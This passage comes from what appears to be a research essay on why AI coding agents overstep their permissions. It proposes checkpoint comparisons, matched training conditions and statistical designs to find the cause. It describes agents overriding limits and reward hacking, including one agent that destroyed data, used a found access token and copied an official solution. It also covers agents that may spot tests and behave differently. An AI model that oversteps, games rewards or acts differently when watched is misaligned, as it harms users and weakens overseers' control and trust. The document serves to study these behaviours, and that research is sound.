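How much this reply adds depends on whether the same signs would have appeared anyway. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone gives even odds to the claim that rewarded oversteps made a production model noticeably more overeager. If a rise in probing is 80% likely when the claim is true and 40% likely when it is false, seeing the rise lifts the claim's probability to 67%. But growing ability or a changing mix of tasks could also produce a rise. If they make it 70% likely when the claim is false, the probability reaches only 53%. The reply is therefore sound in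 principle but may be weak in a particular case.

The rewarded oversteps are stronger evidence than the rise in probing, because they show that the incentive the experimenters created also occurred in OpenAI's training, though how often is unknown. Shen's result held when a quarter of the tasks rewarded violations, but the incentive may be far rarer in a large production run, where other tasks may also penalize overstepping. The size of the effect in Shen's small model therefore can't be used to estimate the effect in a frontier agent.

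## The comparisons that would settle the cause

Researchers could separate the five causes by comparing checkpoints of one model, training copies of it under different rewards, and testing the copies under different prompts and scaffolds. Nobody has published such a study of overeager actions, but most of its parts exist.

### Checkpoints of one model

The simplest comparison is to run the base model, the fine-tuned checkpoint and several checkpoints from reinforcement learning on the same tasks, with the same prompt and scaffold. If the crossing rate jumps between two checkpoints, the training between them probably caused the jump.

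*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, compares training stages for a habit other than overeagerness. The team ran checkpoints of its largest model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks in a live terminal. When the terminal seemed stuck, the agent sometimes tried to interrupt it for five or more turns in a row. This happened in 12.9% of trials before reinforcement learning, 11.6% after it, and under 1% after fine-tuning, which came last for this model, the reverse of the usual order. The training data may explain the drop after fine-tuning. In the fine-tuning transcripts, the agent simply waited in 70.1% of turns after the terminal's output had stopped changing, while in comparable data from an earlier stage it waited in none of 446 such turns.

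A base model is harder to test because it hasn't learned to write commands in the form a scaffold expects. Formatting problems can also occur later in training. The K2 model sent 1.49 unreadable responses per trial before reinforcement learning, 3.26 after it, and 0.11 at release. An agent whose commands the scaffold rejects can't delete anything, so it may look restrained.

Researchers can get round this by starting every checkpoint from the same recorded session, stopped just before the agent has to choose. Lim and Neo's audits already work this way for finished models. Checkpoints that can act would continue the session, and researchers would count the oversteps. For the base model, they would instead compute the probability it gives to several written continuations, such as one that overrides a file lock, one that asks the user, and one that reports that the job can't be done:

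overstep share = P(overstep) / [P(overstep) + P(ask) + P(report)]

If the three probabilities are 0.002, 0.001 and 0.001, the share is 50%, but this is not a crossing rate because 99.6% of the probability went to other continuations. Longer texts also get lower probabilities, so the options should be similar in length, and each should be tested in several wordings. Researchers should compute the same share for the later checkpoints and check whether it tracks how often those checkpoints actually overstep. If it doesn't, the base model's share is of little use as a measure of overstepping.

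Researchers also have to decide which checkpoint counts as the base model. The K2 Team added transcripts of agents at work as soon as it began to extend the model's context, long before reinforcement learning. A base checkpoint that hadn't been trained on those transcripts would have to come from before that point. Even that checkpoint could have picked up habits from other models as well as from human programmers, because about 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining text were synthetic.

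### Histories the model did not write

A model may behave differently when it continues a history it did not write. Lim and Neo acknowledge this weakness in their study. They took all their recordings from Claude Code, tested no Claude models, and did not measure whether the models noticed that the history was not their own. In a comparison of checkpoints, the model's style could move further from the recordings during training, and the effect on its behavior could be mistaken for a change in disposition.

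One check is to have one checkpoint start a task and another finish it, as Liu and Qian (2026) did in *Reach or Solve?*. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, they replayed the first checkpoint's actions and confirmed that the restored situation matched the recording. The reinforcement-trained checkpoint finished 93.8% of the tasks that the fine-tuned one had started and 96.0% of its own. The fine-tuned checkpoint finished 58.6% of the tasks that the reinforcement-trained one had started and 43.8% of its own.

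Neither checkpoint performed noticeably worse when continuing an unfamiliar history. But only 16 of the situations came from the fine-tuned checkpoint, and the two sets may have differed in difficulty. The experiment also measured success at chores, which could stay the same even if a model treated permissions differently when the history was another model's. A study of overeagerness would need each checkpoint to continue recordings from both, and then count the oversteps.

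It would also need full runs, in which each checkpoint generates its own history, to measure the reaching rate. Using only these full runs and dropping those that never reach a boundary would be risky. In Liu and Qian's study, the reinforcement-trained checkpoint got within two actions of success in 82.5% of runs and the fine-tuned one in 13.3%, so the remaining runs would cover different mixes of tasks. When they kept only the runs that got that close, one of their main effects changed sign, although the filtered estimate was very uncertain.

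### Four ways of training the same model

Comparing checkpoints can show when a habit grew, but not which feature of the training made it grow. To find that out, researchers would train copies of one fine-tuned checkpoint under different conditions, with equal compute.

| Condition | What the copies experience |
|---|---|
| Task only | They work alone on long coding tasks and score points for finishing. |
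| Side-effect cost | They do the same tasks but lose points for changes the user did not authorize. |
| Available user | They do the same tasks for the same points, but a simulated user answers questions. |
| Single answers | They do reinforcement learning on mathematics and short programming problems, without tools or files. |

These conditions are meant to identify a cause, so none of them has to produce a good product. Even if a penalty for side effects made an agent too cautious to be useful, the result could still show how strongly the reward controls overstepping.

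Comparing the task-only copies with their starting checkpoint measures the effect of ordinary agentic reinforcement learning. Comparing the task-only copies with the single-answer copies shows whether that effect depends on long tasks with tools or whether any reinforcement learning would produce it. The available-user copies test the theory that agents stop asking questions because nobody answers during training.

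With the same compute, the single-answer copies could get many more updates than the copies trained as agents. By the end of its training, the search agent in *K2-Horizon* produced sessions of about 62,000 tokens, of which it had written only about 10,000. The rest was mostly text returned by its tools, whereas a model solving a mathematics problem writes nearly everything itself. Researchers should therefore save checkpoints often enough to compare the copies at equal numbers of updates as well as at equal compute.

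The shared starting point is essential. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) started reinforcement learning from three stages of the same model's fine-tuning. Training collapsed when it began from the earliest or the latest stage, even though the latest had scored higher than the middle one before reinforcement learning. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites other work in which stronger fine-tuned checkpoints became weaker models after identical reinforcement learning. A result from one checkpoint may therefore not hold for another, so repeating the experiment from a second one would be worth the expense.

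Researchers could also predict the results before training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a fine-tuned checkpoint gives useful information about later misbehaviour, but that reinforcement learning can dramatically change how often the misbehaviour occurs. Two measurements at the start gave better forecasts: how common a behaviour is, and how many standard deviations its reward is above that of the alternatives. The researchers used these to predict whether different reward functions would amplify or suppress a misbehaviour.

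The agent in the earlier worked example starts with workarounds in 20% of attempts, and 60% of those succeed. It scores 0 when it asks and nobody answers. Its average score is therefore 0.12, with a standard deviation of 0.32, and workarounds score on average 1.8 standard deviations higher than asking. If a user answers and asking succeeds 90% of the time, workarounds score 0.8 standard deviations lower than asking. Training copies of the same checkpoint should therefore make them more overeager in the task-only condition and less overeager when a user is available. The opposite result would cast serious doubt on the simple theory of rewards.

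Researchers need to check the training environments for accidental incentives, because an incentive present in one condition but not the others would spoil the comparison. The K2 Team gave its agents a GitHub token so that they could make more requests, but by an oversight the token also gave them access to the team's private repositories, where they could find solutions to their tasks.

Researchers should also track the task score separately from any penalty. One K2 agent's penalized score rose by 21.3 points during training, but its task score rose by only 11.0, so about half of the apparent improvement came from avoiding penalties.

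None of these four conditions varies the pretraining text. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of whether researchers can detect what text a model has learned from, does this on a small scale. The study restarted OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about one billion parameters, from a checkpoint near the end of pretraining and replaced selected pieces of text. The altered model and a control then went through the same later stages, including reinforcement learning. To study overeagerness, researchers could substitute records of programmers who asked before they tidied up. A model this small may be a poor agent, but researchers could still test it on recorded sessions.

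### Combining training, prompt and scaffold

Researchers should then test each checkpoint with both a vague and a clear prompt, in the scaffold used to train it and in a new one. The crossing rates in the table are invented.

| Checkpoint | Vague prompt, training scaffold | Vague prompt, new scaffold | Clear prompt, training scaffold | Clear prompt, new scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 10% | 10% | 4% | 4% |
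| After reinforcement learning | 40% | 20% | 6% | 5% |
| Increase in points | 30 | 10 | 2 | 1 |

In the training scaffold, reinforcement learning adds 30 points under the vague prompt and 2 under the clear one. The difference between these increases is the interaction:

(40 − 10) − (6 − 4) = 28 points

Training made this agent more overeager mainly when the prompt didn't specify the limits. If training and the prompt didn't interact, training would add the same number of points under both prompts.

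The finished model overstepped 40% of the time in one scaffold and 20% in the other, but the fine-tuned checkpoint overstepped equally often in both. This suggests that the difference comes from a habit tied to the training scaffold rather than from the software itself. The K2 Team varies tool names and prompt wording during reinforcement learning to try to prevent such dependence, so its models might show a smaller difference.

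The interaction between training and prompting can depend on whether the effect of training is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. If training raised the rate of overeager actions from 1% to 4% under the clear prompt and from 10% to 40% under the vague one, it would add 3 points in the first case and 30 in the second, but it would quadruple the rate in both. Researchers should therefore publish the rates along with the interaction.

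### How many trials and training runs

Suppose the true crossing rates are 10% and 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a test at the 5% significance level, the number of trials for each rate is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85] / (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680

These are trials in which the agent reaches the boundary. If researchers use full runs and only 20% reach it, they need 3,400 runs for each rate. Detecting a 5-point interaction between rates in this range takes roughly 1,370 trials in each of the four cells. In one comparison with 180 tasks per cell, Liu and Qian found an interaction of 10.6 points in task success, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 20.6.

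The formula assumes independent trials, but attempts from the same recorded session tend to resemble one another, so 680 attempts spread over 100 sessions provide less evidence about coding work in general than 680 attempts from separate sessions would.

More seriously, the formula covers only uncertainty about the particular models tested. If researchers train one copy per condition, no number of trials can show whether the condition or chance variation in training produced the difference. Two runs with identical settings but different random seeds can diverge, as AISI's runs of Olmo 7B did.

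Suppose crossing rates vary between identical training runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. Researchers who compared two such runs, with 680 trials each, would find a "significant" difference about 63% of the time if they treated the trials as the only source of chance. With 6,800 trials each, the figure would be about 88%, because more precise estimates for each run make a chance difference between runs more likely to pass as significant.

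Each condition needs repeated training runs. With a spread of 5 points between runs, detecting a 5-point effect takes about 17 runs per condition. With a spread of 2 points, it takes about four per condition, or 16 across the four conditions. Researchers should measure the spread in a small pilot before choosing the number of runs.

### Ability, suspicion and errors in judging

Copies of a model trained in different ways will differ in ability. A study can allow for this by comparing them at the point where each solves the same share of ordinary tasks, say 50%. It should also report the comparison at equal compute, which includes any effect that training has through ability. Both comparisons should count failed attempts to overstep, since otherwise an agent that tried to overstep and failed would look restrained.

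A study of overeagerness could ask each copy of the model whether the user had authorized an action. If all the copies answered correctly but some took the action anyway, misunderstanding would be an unlikely reason for the difference. Højmark and colleagues ran a similar check to see whether later checkpoints of o3 knew more about what the grader preferred. All four checkpoints recalled the preference almost perfectly when asked, although the later ones seemed slightly better at using it while writing code.

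Another problem is that a later checkpoint may be better at spotting a test. Continuing a recorded session instead of inventing one helps. When Lim and Neo had a model judge compare transcripts with real ones, it picked their continued sessions as the real one 42% of the time, the genuine sessions they came from 43% of the time, and audits invented from scratch 29% of the time. But agents don't always say when they suspect a test, so a low rate of stated suspicion doesn't mean they suspected nothing. Dropping the runs in which an agent voices suspicion would also remove different kinds of task from different copies, so researchers should report results with and without those runs.

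Errors by the judge usually make real differences look smaller. Suppose it catches 90% of oversteps and wrongly flags 5% of the other runs. True rates of 10% and 15% would be measured as 13.5% and 17.75%, and the study would need about 1,140 trials to measure each rate instead of 680. If the judge's error rates differ between conditions, they can also create a false difference. For example, if it wrongly flagged 5% of acceptable runs in one condition and 10% in another, two copies that both overstep in 10% of runs would be measured at 13.5% and 18%. This could happen if one kind of training taught agents to describe their actions in more alarming terms.

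The judge should not know which training each copy of the model received, and people should check samples from every condition. Lim and Neo hid the model's identity from their human checker, but the checker reviewed only 30 audits. Where possible, a program should compare the files before and after the run, so that nobody has to interpret the agent's account of it.

A test should also be able to detect a disposition that researchers have trained into a model on purpose. Højmark and colleagues trained three models to favour the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks their method correctly identified which authority each model favoured. A study of overeagerness could include a copy of the model deliberately rewarded for overstepping. If the test missed the overstepping in that copy, finding no difference among the other copies would not be evidence that they behaved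 the same.

### Results that would favour each cause

| Candidate cause | Result that would favour it | What could produce a similar result |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic reinforcement learning | Task-only copies cross more often than their starting checkpoint and than equally able single-answer copies, across several training runs. | Later checkpoints react differently to a history they did not write. |
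| Pretraining | The base model already prefers overstepping to asking, and changing the pretraining text changes the crossing rate after identical later training. | The pretraining text includes work by other models that were already overeager. |
| Prompt | Every checkpoint crosses much more often under the vague prompt, by about the same amount before and after reinforcement learning. | The clear prompt makes agents suspect a test. |
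| Scaffold | Every checkpoint crosses more often when the scaffold grants wide permissions, again by about the same amount. | One scaffold rejects more badly formatted commands and so prevents some oversteps by accident. |
| Greater ability | Trained copies overstep more in full runs, but cross no more often than the starting checkpoint from the same recorded sessions. | The training was too short for a rare habit to spread. |

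Several of these results could appear together. For instance, if the crossing rate rose in the task-only copies and fell in the copies with an available user, reinforcement learning would be a cause of both the rise and the fall. If the rate rose equally in the task-only and single-answer copies, the rise would not be specific to long agentic tasks.

### Who could run the study

Outside researchers could begin with Olmo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the release includes all intermediate checkpoints as well as the final model from each stage. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the successive versions of Olmo 3 7B, from the base model through fine-tuning and preference training to the final version. Ai2 later made Olmo 3.1 Think 32B by continuing its best reinforcement learning run for much longer. Researchers could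 therefore test for overeagerness after different amounts of the same training.

The Olmo 3 report lists reasoning and tool use as its aims, and training for these differs from training on long coding tasks. A rise in overstepping along the Olmo chain might therefore be better evidence about reinforcement learning in general than about the agentic kind. Ai2 has released other models since, including the SERA coding agents in February 2026 and Olmo Hybrid in March, but its monthly headlines up to November 2026 don't mention an Olmo 4. Ai2's *omai compute now live* describes work on reinforcement learning for agents, but those agents search for information.

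Many other open model families don't include the reinforcement learning stage. *Coopshift* (2026) collected 21 checkpoints, with a base, a fine-tuned and a final "aligned" model from each of seven families. In at least four families, including Olmo 3, the aligned model it used came from preference training, in which the model does not act in an environment.

*K2-Horizon* comes closest to what the study needs. The K2 Team has released 380 checkpoints from every stage of training its six models, along with its reinforcement learning code. The largest model was trained on two kinds of agentic task. In one, the agent used tools while a simulated user answered its questions. In the other, it worked alone in a sandbox and handed in files. These resemble the available-user and task-only conditions, but the two kinds also differed in content, scoring and settings, so comparing the resulting agents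 would give only suggestive evidence.

The 32B and 36B-A4B models in that family would make better starting points for the matched training. The team fine-tuned both but used no reinforcement learning on either, and they still passed 62.6% and 58.6% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. They are far more competent than the four-billion-parameter agents in most existing experiments. The 36B-A4B model also uses only about four billion parameters at a time, so training it should take less compute.

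However, their history still includes reinforcement learning. The K2 Team generated the fine-tuning transcripts mainly with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, the model whose developer warned of "excessive proactiveness". If the 32B model is overeager, it might have learned this by imitating Kimi K3. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning the earlier checkpoint again without Kimi K3's transcripts.

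An easier first step would be to repeat one of the team's audits on earlier checkpoints. The audit found that 24 of the largest model's 500 successful runs on Terminal-Bench (4.8%) involved reward hacking. In one run, the agent accidentally destroyed the data it was supposed to recover, came across an access token in its environment, and then found the official solution online. The team audited only the released model, so the result doesn't show which stage of training introduced the behaviour.

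A well-funded group could run the full experiment, though it would be expensive. Reinforcement learning for the largest K2 model took 4.7 days, so 16 runs of that length would take about 75 days back to back on the same hardware. Smaller models should need less time.

Even a well-run study of open models would not show how often production training at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rewards overstepping. Only those companies could test checkpoints from their production runs, compare the rewards for overstepping and restrained attempts at the same tasks, or repeat part of a run with different rewards. Some of this is practical, since OpenAI let Højmark and colleagues publish results from several checkpoints of an o3 run without releasing the models. A developer could publish in the same way how often each checkpoint oversteps, how many updates it had received, and the share of training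 tasks in which overstepping increased the reward.
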